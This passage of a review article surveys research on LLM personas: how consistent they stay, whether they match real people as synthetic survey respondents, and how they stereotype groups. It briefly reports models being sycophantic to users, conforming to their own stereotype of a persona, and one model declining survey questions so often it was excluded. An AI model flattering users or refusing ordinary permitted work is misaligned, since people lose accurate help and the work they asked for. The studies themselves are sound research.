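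Assigning a persona also affects traits that the prompt doesn't mention. In Qwen-2.5 32B, sad personas came across as more introverted and less conscientious than happy ones, and personas on the economic right as less agreeable than those on the left. All the occupational personas except the economist were extroverts.

Consistency was highest in surveys, essays and posts. In the chats, Reusens and colleagues found no significant difference between traits that were in the persona and traits that weren't. This result makes the models look less consistent than they are, because the scoring treats a reply that shows no clear trait as if the model had picked one at random. A model playing a libertarian has little reason to mention taxes when asked about music, and presumably a real libertarian could leave them out too. Still, a casual chat with a companion or a simulated focus group may show very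 little of the assigned persona.

### Fading over a hundred turns

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, among them Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The characters included the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In half the conversations the user interviewed the character, and in the other half the user asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe for shortbread or an itinerary for Lyon.

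Because running a fresh conversation for every test question would have cost too much, the researchers generated each long conversation in advance, cut it off at ten points and added the same test questions at each point. They could then compare answers to the same question after no conversation, a dozen rounds and a hundred rounds, with everything else unchanged.

All the measures of character declined, including knowledge, style and personality scores. The conversations fitted easily within the models' context limits, so the models could still read the system prompt. Knowledge, style and staying in character declined more when the user wanted practical help, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that such requests move a model back towards the default Assistant. The characters also became more like the model without a persona in these conversations. By the end, a program that searched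 for wording typical of either the characters or the model without a persona found 41 percent fewer distinguishing patterns.

The interviews may have preserved the characters better because, as with the pirate, the transcript was full of replies in character. In a conversation about shortbread, each reply shows some of the persona but is mostly about shortbread, so after fifty replies the transcript reads mostly like a helpful assistant's.

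Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some. The models also followed instructions less well in character than as the default Assistant, and this difference narrowed as the character faded. Personas can also change which requests a model refuses.

Few users will see the later stages of this decline, since 100 rounds is longer than 99.99 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a large public collection. Famous characters may also fade more visibly than ordinary people. Readers would notice if Lestat lost his grand manner, but a 58-year-old Catholic woman from the West could lose her opinions without any change of style. Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't test demographic personas, so we don't know how long Teresa's views would last.

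### Saying one thing and doing another

Researchers usually use a questionnaire to check whether a model has adopted an assigned value or trait. This is a weak test because the model can answer by little more than matching words, for example when the prompt says "You are cautious and self-controlled" and the questionnaire asks whether the respondent acts on impulse. A better test is whether the persona changes the model's decisions in a task that doesn't mention the trait.

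*The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares the effect of personas on questionnaire answers with their effect on behaviour. People with more self-control tend to take fewer risks, and agreeable people tend to give in to others. The researchers gave models a persona high in self-regulation and measured their risk-taking, then gave them one high in agreeableness and measured their sycophancy, or tendency to go along with the user. They wrote each persona in three ways taken from earlier studies. The personas shifted the questionnaire answers as intended but had little or no consistent effect on behaviour. A developer who wants a careful financial assistant could therefore get one that describes itself as careful but takes the same risks as before.

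Models' self-reports also differ from their recommendations when no persona is assigned. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into realistic situations and compared 25 models' answers to both. The self-reports were poor predictors of what the models recommended, and ranking the models by self-report often gave a different order from ranking them by their recommendations. Some of the mismatch is defensible, because a model may describe itself as generally giving weight to other people's perspectives and still advise against doing so when the other person's opinion is harmful.

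Part of the problem may be that the questions are too broad. "I see myself as someone who is reserved" covers many situations, and even in people a general trait only roughly predicts any single act. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues for "selective coherence", in which self-reports match behaviour under some conditions and not others. It compares broad personality scales with questions about a specific behaviour, and asks the questions either in the same session as the task or in a separate one. In a shared session, a model's description of itself as cautious is still in its context when it does the task, so agreement may only show that the model is consistent with its earlier answers.

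Assigned traits do affect some choices. A third of the questions that Zhou and colleagues used were decisions, such as the one between the clean-up and the exhibition, and short persona statements changed the answers. But choosing between two described activities is much like filling in a questionnaire, since in both the model has to pick the answer that suits the character. When a task requires the model to manage risk or resist a user's mistake, it has other things to consider, and the character may stop influencing its choices. Developers should test an assigned value on the kind of decision their product will make before relying on it.

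### Whether political personas weigh evidence like partisans

*Motivated reasoning* is judging evidence by whether it supports the conclusion one wants. A persona would show it by treating the same evidence differently depending on which side it helps. A Republican persona's opposition to a tax isn't enough to show motivated reasoning, because the model may only have retrieved a typical Republican opinion.

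In the closest large experiment, *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave political personas balanced information and measured how their views changed. They built a persona with 13 attributes, including party, for each of 526 registered American voters who had taken part in a deliberative event in 2019. GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions before and after reading the event's briefings on subjects such as immigration and health care, and four other models answered 20. Five questions were about people on the other side, such as whether "those people" were thinking clearly.

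The table shows the average change in hostility towards the other side, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Respondents | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |

Only GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, which looks like partisans hardening their views. Wali and Tayyab call it "self-sycophancy", meaning that the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people on four of the five questions about the other side, but on only 12 of the 47 questions about policy.

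The detailed results fit partisan reasoning less well. Hostility rose by 0.37 among Democratic personas and 0.41 among Republican ones, but by 0.69 among independents, who have the least reason to defend a party. A stereotype that politically engaged Americans are angry would explain this better than party loyalty.

As a control, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, and hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Apparently, adding almost any long text to the prompt shifts the answers, so more than half of Gemini's 1.36-point fall may be unrelated to politics. Measured against the same control, the political briefing's effect on GPT-5.1 is larger, at 1.25 points instead of 0.50.

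The human participants also met and deliberated, while the models only read. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the way political personas respond to information differs widely between models, but weaker evidence about what causes those differences.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political studies on ten models without personas. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. The models' changes across conditions didn't strongly match those of people in any of the four studies. But a model without a persona has no party affiliation, so this result doesn't rule out partisan reasoning in a model that has been told it is a Republican. The researchers also had to exclude many models from some comparisons,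 and Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four, because they declined to answer so often.

Pate and colleagues cite two studies, by Dash and others and by Cho and others, in which assigned traits biased models' responses in ways that resembled motivated reasoning. A direct test is to show a Republican and a Democratic persona the same table of results about, say, gun control, then swap the column headings so the numbers support the other side. If each persona reads the table correctly when the results favour its party and makes mistakes when they don't, the identity has affected how the model interprets evidence as well as which opinion it gives.

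## Comparisons with real people's answers

Synthetic respondents match real people's answers most closely on questions that pollsters ask often, such as which party Americans will vote for. They do much worse on new questions and on differences between groups.

### The case for synthetic respondents

In 2023, Argyle and others wrote backstories for thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. They gave these to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and had it predict each person's vote. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 between predicted and real votes, where 1 is perfect agreement.

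Argyle and others looked for a property they called *algorithmic fidelity*. A model has it if, given a description of a group, it reproduces the pattern of that group's answers, including how members differ from one another. This requires more than predicting what the average American thinks. If models had this property in general, a researcher could simulate the answers of 500 rural Catholics without recruiting any, because the training text would already contain enough information about what such people think.

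The voting result is less surprising given that the backstories included party and ideology, since few Republicans vote for a Democrat. The research notes *AI-generated survey data* report that the method failed for independents, whose party label gives the model little information about how they vote.

Park and others tried much richer descriptions. They built an agent from each of the 1,052 long interviews mentioned earlier and compared its answers with the person's own. On the General Social Survey, which covers a wide range of Americans' attitudes, GPT-4o reached a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, this score divides the agent's match rate by the rate at which participants match themselves. If participants repeat 80 percent of their answers, an agent that matches 68 percent scores 0.85. In economic games, where people decide how to share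 money, the interviews gave no advantage.

The interviews may not be essential. Fröhling and colleagues, who review this work, note that agents built from survey answers did about as well, while agents that had only age, gender, race and ideology did much worse. They also cite Hwang and others, who found that the three past opinions most similar to the new question were as useful as a person's demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions together.

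Fröhling and colleagues expect personas to help most on questions that divide people. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model without a persona will probably give it too, and adding a persona can only move the model away from that answer. They set out to test this on twenty questions from each of four surveys in the United States and Germany. In earlier studies of people labelling text, however, persona prompting worked better when the labellers mostly agreed.

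### Four ways to match people

A synthetic survey can match real people's average answer, the spread of their answers, the differences between groups or the answers of individuals. Doing well on one of these can mean doing badly on another.

Suppose that 55 of 100 people in a group support a new bus lane and 45 oppose it. A researcher gives the model a persona for each person, and all the personas have the same few attributes. If the model correctly predicts that support is more likely and always gives the most likely answer, all 100 personas will support the lane. An almost evenly divided group will look unanimous, but the model's answers will still match those of 55 of the 100 people.

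The model could instead answer at random, with a 55 percent chance of support each time. The total would then be right on average, but the expected share of individuals it matched would fall to

$$0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$$

So the method that is slightly better for individuals is far worse for the group. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports prompts that did this in practice, improving the match to individuals' answers but worsening the match to the spread of answers across the group.

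A model that always gives a group's most likely answer can also hide or exaggerate differences between groups. If one group supports a bus lane by 55 to 45 and a second supports it by 65 to 35, the model shows both as unanimously in favor, and the real ten-point difference disappears. If the second group instead opposes the lane by 55 to 45, the real difference is still ten points, but the model shows a difference of 100 points.

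Any score also needs a baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses a lookup table of how real people with the same demographics usually answered the question. Anyone who has run the survey can make this table with little extra work, so a model that doesn't score higher than the table adds nothing to the survey.

### How many respondents a model is worth

Pollsters think about accuracy in terms of sample size, and Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, put models on the same scale. A model is worth $r$ respondents if its estimates are as accurate, averaged over many questions, as a poll of $r$ randomly chosen people. If $\theta_k$ is the true share of people who choose option $k$, and $c_k$ is the model's estimate, then

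$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \theta_k(1-\theta_k)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k (c_k-\theta_k)^2\right]}$$

The top line is the expected squared error of a poll of one person, and the bottom line is the model's squared error. On questions like the one about the bus lane, a model that shows the group as unanimous has an error of 0.405, compared with 0.495 for a single respondent, so it is about as accurate as a poll of 1.2 people.

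Bang and colleagues described a population to sixteen models and asked what percentage of it would choose each answer to a survey question. On 961 questions from older surveys, the least accurate model did as well as a poll of 6 people, and the most accurate, Claude Fable 5.2, did as well as a poll of 23. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49 people. When opinion is split 60 to 40, a poll of 23 people typically misses by about 10 percentage points and a poll of 49 by about 7.

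The models did better on the new polls mainly because most of these came from the United States and Western Europe. On surveys of Africa and Latin America, even the best model was only as accurate as a survey of fewer than 20 people. Its errors were also uneven. It beat its overall score of 23 on three quarters of the older questions, but the worst tenth caused half of its squared error. A client who needs the answer to one question can't tell in advance whether the model will do well on it.

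When Bang and colleagues had a model answer as sixteen individual people, the results weren't consistently better than when they simply asked it for percentages. A researcher who only wants a national average may therefore have no reason to use personas.

Models do much better on familiar questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four attempts by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. For the latest and most elaborate, Verasight drew 1,000 adults from census records and used about 15,000 real interviews to predict each one's party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each adult was to choose each answer to 16 questions.

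| Question | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress, by party | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |
| All 16 questions | 6.6 |

The first two errors are close to what a repeat poll of 1,000 people would produce by chance. Party, ideology and past vote almost determine the answers to those questions, and the model's training data probably included thousands of polls on them. The data could not have included polls on the US military action in Venezuela, which took place after training. Simulating 5,000 people instead of 500 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces chance error and the remaining error was mostly bias in the model's answers.

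Morris and colleagues estimate that more than half of the 6.6-point error came from wrong guesses about the politics of the people in the census records, rather than from GPT-5.4. In an earlier Verasight test, which used real respondents' traits but covered subjects such as health care and education, the average error was 14.5 points.

Pew Research Center, a non-profit pollster, built digital twins of its own panel members by giving a model each person's demographic profile and earlier answers. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated the public mood poorly. Pew and Verasight both have a stake in human polling, and Courtney Kennedy, a vice president at Pew, says "We only interview real people." But Bang and colleagues, who work at universities in Switzerland and South Korea, got results that were not much better for models used alone.

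### Too little variety

Synthetic respondents also tend to be too similar to one another and too consistent. Suchecki and Florès created theirs from the demographics and values of 14,000 Europeans, then measured how many independent ways the answers varied across 15 attitude questions. The result would be 1 if a single left-right scale determined every answer, and 15 if the answers were all unrelated. It was nearly 10 for real people and about 5 for the synthetic respondents.

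Suchecki and Florès call this *over-determination*, meaning that the persona determines the synthetic answers far more than the same facts determine a real person's. Given that Teresa is Catholic and values tradition, a model may infer her views on immigration, the courts and her own happiness from those two facts. Real women who match her description would often give answers the model didn't predict.

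*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that models chose the ends of rating scales less often than people did, by 22 percentage points on average, and the midpoint 17 points more often. A correlation between synthetic and human averages can't reveal this, because the averages may rise and fall together even if no synthetic respondent strongly agrees with anything.

Models don't always favour the middle, though. In the study of prompt changes, 26 percent of real respondents chose the neutral option on a question labelled VAXSAFE, but the models avoided it. People often choose a neutral option because they have no opinion, whereas a model given a persona with traits such as party and age can nearly always infer one. In their first test, Morris and colleagues likewise got almost no "don't know" answers to a question about zoning rules, even though many people have no view on the subject.

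These distortions matter most to researchers who want to explain opinions as well as count them. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested how well statistical models trained on synthetic answers predicted human outcomes. Their average $R^2$ was −0.14, where predicting the same average for everyone scores 0. Models trained on human answers scored 0.42 higher. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had earlier found a similar problem in ChatGPT personas' answers about their feelings towards political and social groups. According to the notes that also summarise Park's results, 48 percent of the statistical relationships they estimated from synthetic data were wrong, and some had the opposite sign. A researcher studying why people distrust the courts could therefore reach a false conclusion even if the synthetic sample's average level of trust was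 correct.

### Differences between groups

The main reason to use demographic personas is to estimate how groups differ, since a model can estimate a national average without them. The broadest test is *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), which covers three leading models and ten surveys of Americans and Canadians. The surveys asked about seven subjects, including health, crime and technology, and the paper grouped people by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than simply using the survey's overall average for every group.

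A researcher who had the overall survey average would have done better to use it and ignore the personas. But the average is unknown without a survey, so this doesn't prove that the models are useless where no data exist.

Bang and colleagues got a more favourable result. For a typical subgroup, their strongest model estimated the group's answers as accurately as a survey of 27 of its members would, while the national average was only as accurate as a survey of 15. Their choice of groups may explain why the model did better. They included parties, ideologies and supporters of each presidential candidate, and on a question about Trump, both Democrats and Republicans are far from the national average. Men and women usually differ much less from the average, so it is much harder for a model to improve on it.

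Studies also differ on whether models exaggerate or shrink group differences. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's twins exaggerated them and portrayed some answers as nearly universal. In Verasight's test, both parties looked too moderate, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The national figures were much closer to the real results because some of these errors cancelled out.

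The form of the model's answers could be part of the reason. Pew had the model fill in questionnaires as each person, and a model that tends to choose the likeliest option can turn a small difference into a large one, as in the bus lane example. Verasight asked for probabilities, and a model that avoids extreme probabilities can give everyone a figure near 50 percent. This can't explain everything, because Ratto found exaggerated differences on some subjects and compressed ones on others. The models also seldom identified the groups that differed most.

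In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested fourteen models on American surveys about inequality and national identity. The models generally made groups look too similar. They preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but shrank or even reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality, especially between religious and ethnic groups. A model can guess from someone's income that they have little saved, but it can't tell from income what they think the government should do about it.

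Models can also misrepresent people's circumstances. In Ratto's study, they erased differences between groups in access to services and other everyday experiences. A policymaker who used synthetic respondents to find out which groups struggle to see a doctor could wrongly conclude that all groups struggle equally.

Errors tend to be largest for people with less power or less presence in the training text. Ratto found lower accuracy for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. Pew's worst results included those for Black adults and Republicans. On VAXSAFE, all three models tested were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. Republicans are neither a small nor a poor group, so disadvantage can't explain the errors for them. A political lean in the models is a likelier cause.

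Some of the error may come from the persona itself. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, gave two models 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without a persona made from eight attributes of a real American respondent. Across more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs, the persona brought no clear overall improvement and often made the match with respondents' real answers significantly worse. The match hardly changed for most questions, and the declines were concentrated in a few questions and in underrepresented groups.

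Both models were small, and one, Llama-2-13B, dates from 2023, so frontier models may well use the attributes better. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, 2026) tested 18 models, from tiny ones to large commercial ones, against a major American election survey. The models varied greatly, but weak results for subgroups and sensitivity to prompt wording were common.

### Predicting individuals

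In Hu and Collier's study of people labelling text, personal attributes usually explained under 10 percent of the variation, so even a model that drew exactly the right conclusions from a persona would miss most of the disagreement between two labellers. Adding the persona changed the model's labels modestly. According to Fröhling and colleagues, the largest gains were likely on tasks where people's answers varied but were close together on the scale.

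Taday Morocho and colleagues also cite Sun and others, who asked whether naming a demographic group in the prompt brings a model's subjective judgements closer to that group's. It did not do so consistently, and for some groups the match got worse.

Digital twins have an advantage over such personas because the prompt includes the person's own earlier answers. Wang and colleagues tested how much a demographic profile adds to those answers. They gave models eight earlier answers from a real respondent and varied the accompanying profile. Some prompts used the respondent's own profile, with 15 fields such as age, education and religion. Others used someone else's profile, a census record, a synthetic persona or no profile.

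If Teresa's profile helps the model predict her next answer, replacing it with that of a 30-year-old Baptist man while keeping her eight answers in the prompt should make the prediction worse. Her own profile helped only a little with individual answers. For national averages, most of the benefit remained across the eleven open models when a census record or a synthetic persona replaced the real profile. A plausible mix of people was enough, and matching each profile to the right person mattered little.

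Comparisons between groups improved only when the model was given the respondent's own profile. But when Wang and colleagues shuffled the profiles and sorted the answers by the label in the prompt, the group differences mostly followed the label. If the prompt called Teresa a Baptist, her twin tended to give the answers the model associates with Baptists, even when the prompt also included eight of her own answers. A company therefore can't establish that it has captured the views of its Catholics and Baptists just by showing that their twins differ in the right way.

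The extra information also reduces privacy. In the Pew data, four demographic fields singled out 0.1 percent of respondents, the eight earlier answers singled out 18 percent, and the two together singled out 90 percent. Sending the full prompt to an outside company therefore shares a profile that is unique to most respondents, which is hard to justify when the goal is a national average that a census record would estimate equally well.

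Evidence on very detailed twins is mixed. Park's agents did much better when given interviews or survey answers than when given four demographic facts. But Wang and colleagues cite a study in which twins built from hundreds of a person's answers behaved much like twins given only demographics. Hwang's three well-chosen opinions suggest that the relevance of the earlier answers may matter more than their number. For example, knowing what Teresa thinks of one senator helps a model guess what she thinks of another, while 300 of her answers about shopping might not.

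In the 2025 study of about a million generated personas, which Taday Morocho and colleagues summarise, simulated populations moved further from real election results and survey answers as the model generated more of their attributes. Each invented detail, like the truck in Teresa's backstory, comes from the model's own associations, so adding more can compound the same errors.

### The 2026 midterms

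An upcoming election is a good test because a model can't have been trained on its result. The US midterms of November 2026 gave researchers a chance to see whether synthetic voters could forecast an election.

In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated a week of polling for the House of Representatives. Their personas had synthetic biographies and memories of important events, and some also read news before answering. The model first worked through whether each persona would vote and then for whom, following research on how people arrive at survey answers. The simulation produced a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

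A simpler version with only demographics had leaned less towards the Democrats, so the added detail moved the estimate towards the polls but overshot them by a wide margin. Jonaitis and colleagues describe a persistent leftward bias. The polling average isn't the election result, but the polls would have had to be very wrong for 18.7 points to be a good forecast.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested persona-based forecasts of Senate races against actual votes. In each of 14 states, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a population matched to the 2024 election results and to Pew's 2026 figures on party support. GPT-6 Sol then estimated how each persona would vote. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

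| Measure | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight sells human surveys, so it benefits from this result. The result is also closer than the company's headline answer, "No", suggests. The synthetic voters predicted only one fewer winner correctly, and fourteen races in one election are a small sample. A polling average also combines several polls, so a campaign that could afford only one would probably have had an error larger than 6.4 points. But Verasight's synthetic voters depended on real voting results and a real survey, so they are a poor example of polling without people.

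Most of the gap came from the overall lean. The squared error in the table is the square of the average lean plus the variation around it, so the errors that would remain without the lean are

$$\sqrt{8.3^2 - 5.7^2} \approx 6.0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{6.4^2 - 3.8^2} \approx 5.1$$

for the synthetic voters and the polls. Had Verasight known in September that its model leaned 5.7 points towards the Republicans, it could have subtracted the lean and beaten the uncorrected polls. But it could only learn this in November, and Jonaitis and colleagues' personas leaned the other way.

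The synthetic voters again mostly matched the CNN Voter Poll on which groups were more Democratic, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated the differences between groups. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These are the voters a campaign most needs to understand, because it can already predict how committed partisans will vote.

### Calibration, richer data and pilot studies

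Defenders of synthetic respondents mainly answer results like these by proposing to correct the errors, give the models better information, or use the models only for early tests that will later be confirmed with real people.

Correcting a model's estimates works if its errors are regular. In one study cited in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, GPT-3.5 estimated what people would pay for extra laptop storage and memory at 64 to 90 percent of the real amounts. To correct these estimates, a company would have to raise one by more than half and another by about a tenth, and it could learn the right increase for each feature only by asking people.

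Bang and colleagues analyse a more general correction. Suppose a model estimates that 50 percent of voters approve of the governor and 44 percent approve of a senator. If a real survey puts the governor at 56 percent, the researcher adds the same six points to the senator, who also ends up at 50. When the model's two errors are equally large on average and have a correlation of $\rho$, this multiplies its worth in respondents by

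$$\frac{1}{2(1-\rho)}$$

At a correlation of 0.8, the model with the correction is equivalent to 2.5 times as many respondents as without it. At 0.5 the correction has no effect, and below that it makes the model's estimates worse. So a governor's rating is a sensible guide to a senator's, but probably a bad guide to opinion on school meals.

Putting real results in the prompt had a similar benefit. On questions from weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was as informative as 31 respondents when the prompt included no results, 39 when it included the results of three other questions from the same poll, and 51 when it included half the poll. For subgroups, adding the overall result for the question raised the strongest model's equivalent from 27 respondents to 163.

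This is the best evidence that synthetic respondents can save money, but the savings depend on first surveying real people. It also matters that those people answered the same survey, since recent results from other pollsters hardly helped. When a pollster had asked the identical question a few weeks earlier, that old result was worth 286 respondents, and averaging in an unaided model's estimate improved it by at most 1 percent.

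Researchers can also average a model's estimate with a new poll. With the best weights, combining $n$ real people with a model worth $r$ respondents is equivalent to polling $n + r$ people. For a poll of 1,000, a model worth 23 increases the effective sample size by about 2 percent. For a subgroup with only 30 members in the sample, a model worth 163 would increase it from 30 to 193. But 163 is an average over groups, and Ratto's results suggest that the model may be least reliable for minorities, who often have too few respondents.

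Combining models adds little accuracy because they make much the same mistakes. The sixteen models Bang and colleagues tested were together as informative as 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

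Adding more data about each person has had mixed results. Verasight added turnout histories, an opinion about tariffs and a newer model to its early personas, which improved some estimates and worsened others. Having the model reason step by step about each persona before answering helped more, cutting the average error in the later system from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. The polling company Gallup is now conducting in-depth interviews with members of its American panel to build agents like Park's, and says it wants them to "deepen, not replace" its understanding of people. Park's results give some reason to expect this to work for lasting attitudes, but even a detailed interview can't record what someone thinks of events that happen after it.

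Of the uses for synthetic respondents, pilot studies require the least accuracy. A researcher with ten versions of a message might try them all on a model and then test the best three on people. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) supports this use, because its simulated subjects often reacted to a change in the same direction as people did, even when the size of the reaction was wrong. Adding simulated data to a small human sample sometimes improved estimates, but under the sampling biases tested, estimates from the human sample alone were more accurate on average.

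When a researcher screens messages with a model and then tests the remaining ones on people, the human test will identify messages that scored well only with the model, but it can't identify rejected messages that people would have liked, because the researcher never shows those to anyone. This matters most for messages aimed at young people, independents or minorities, whose reactions the model is most likely to predict incorrectly. Including one or two rejected messages in the human test would show how often this happens, but would require a few more interviews.

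## Studies of how assigned groups are portrayed

Many personas produce long text rather than survey answers, as chatbots, fictional customers or members of a simulated focus group. A model can predict how a group votes and still portray its members as stereotypes. To study this, researchers look for words that distinguish the texts a model generates for one group, measure how much those texts discuss identity instead of the topic, and check whether they vary as much as texts written by people. They can also ask members of the group to write comparable texts or read the model's.

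### Words that mark a group

Linguists call a form *marked* if it adds something to the ordinary one, as "lioness" does to "lion". Similarly, American texts often mention someone's race only if the person isn't white. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, used this idea to look for stereotypes without choosing the words in advance. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" and collected 2,700 descriptions, covering five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They treated "White" and "man" as the unmarked defaults and kept the words that were significantly more common in descriptions of a group than in those of the default.

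Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, later used the same test and give its formula. Suppose a word appears $c_1$ times in $N_1$ words about the group, $c_2$ times in $N_2$ words about the default, and $p$ times in all $P$ words of the collection. Its score is

$$\delta = \frac{\log\frac{c_1+p}{N_1-c_1+P-p} - \log\frac{c_2+p}{N_2-c_2+P-p}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{c_1+p}+\frac{1}{c_2+p}}}$$

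and a score above 1.96 makes the word distinctive of the group. If "resilience" appears 40 times in 10,000 words about Black women and 5 times in 10,000 words about white men, and there are no other texts, it scores about 3.0. A word that appears twice in the first set and never in the second scores only 0.8, since two occurrences could easily be chance.

The distinctive words in descriptions of Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "silky". Those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curves", those for Middle Eastern personas included "headscarf" and "religious", and those for non-binary personas included "identity", "norms" and "expectations". "Resilience" appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour.

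None of the main distinctive words was negative, but Cheng and colleagues argue that praise can also do harm. They cite research linking the ideal of the Strong Black Woman to psychological distress and poor health, and they think that celebrating people for enduring hardship makes the hardship seem normal. Some compliments also imply that a trait is surprising in the group being described. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was distinctive only of women and "powerful" only of Black personas, possibly because OpenAI had tried to counteract stereotypes.

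Cheng and colleagues compared the models' descriptions with those Black and white Americans had given Kambhatla and others in response to similar prompts. Using published lists of stereotypical traits, they found more stereotypes in the models' descriptions. But the lists were a poor measure of stereotyping, because GPT-3.5 also called its white personas "tall" and "athletic", which are on the list for Black people.

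A marked word shows that two sets of texts differ, but it can still be an accurate description. Many Black women do have coily hair, and a model given only a persona's race and gender has little else to describe. The finding would be more worrying if the texts still focused on identity when the persona had something else to talk about.

### Measuring caricature

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) tested GPT-4 for caricature by giving it both a persona and a topic. They call a text a caricature if a classifier can tell it from what an unspecified "person" writes on the topic and the text exaggerates the features that define the persona. When a non-binary persona posted about computers and electronics, for example, the post was mostly about identity.

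To measure exaggeration, they generated 100 texts with both the persona and the topic, 100 with only the topic, and 100 with only the persona. They then placed the texts on a scale running from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. If $s$ is a set's average position on that scale, then

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{s_{\text{persona, topic}} - s_{\text{topic}}}{s_{\text{persona}} - s_{\text{topic}}}$$

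A post scores 0 if it reads like anyone's post on the subject and 1 if it reads as if the persona had been given no subject.

In simulated online forums, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores, while the personas of men and women had low scores. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced more caricature than specific ones. A question about overcoming a fear of driving gives the model a specific problem to address, whereas the topic "cars" leaves a Hispanic persona room to talk about being Hispanic. Researchers can therefore reduce caricature fairly easily by asking narrower questions.

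A low caricature score doesn't rule out stereotypes. When prompted to write as a woman and given no topic, GPT-4 wrote a post praising a new vacuum cleaner, although this persona's caricature scores were among the lowest.

### Speaking as outsiders see a group

Both 2023 studies leave open whether the personas sound like members of the group or like outsiders' ideas of them. Angelina Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this directly in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, with 3,200 Americans and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Members of each group answered open questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered the same questions when prompted to "Speak from the perspective of" each identity.

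The researchers expected the models to resemble the outsiders because outsiders write much of the text that names a group. They call this fault *misportrayal*.

They collected 100 answers from each source, removed words that named the identity, and measured whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'. They used six measures of closeness because there are many reasonable ways to compare texts. The table shows how often a model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders', across all combinations of model, question and measure.

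| Persona | "What is it like to be…?" (24 comparisons) | Political questions (48 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models also resembled outsiders in more than half the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. The six measures overlap, so their results aren't independent. Not every identity showed the pattern, and the effect disappeared when the task was to explain whether a message was offensive, because the assigned identity hardly changed the answers.

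White people may head the first column because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, white Americans seldom write about being white, so much of the text that mentions it comes from other people. For non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the problem is instead that other people discuss them constantly. When assigned the persona of a person with impaired vision, one model began its answer on immigration with regret that it couldn't "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border", which few sighted people have observed either.

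The models' answers may resemble the outsiders' partly because of the task. Both were playing a part, which encourages mentioning the identity, while the members were answering as themselves. Synthetic respondents also play a part, though, so the comparison is a fair test of them.

### Flattening

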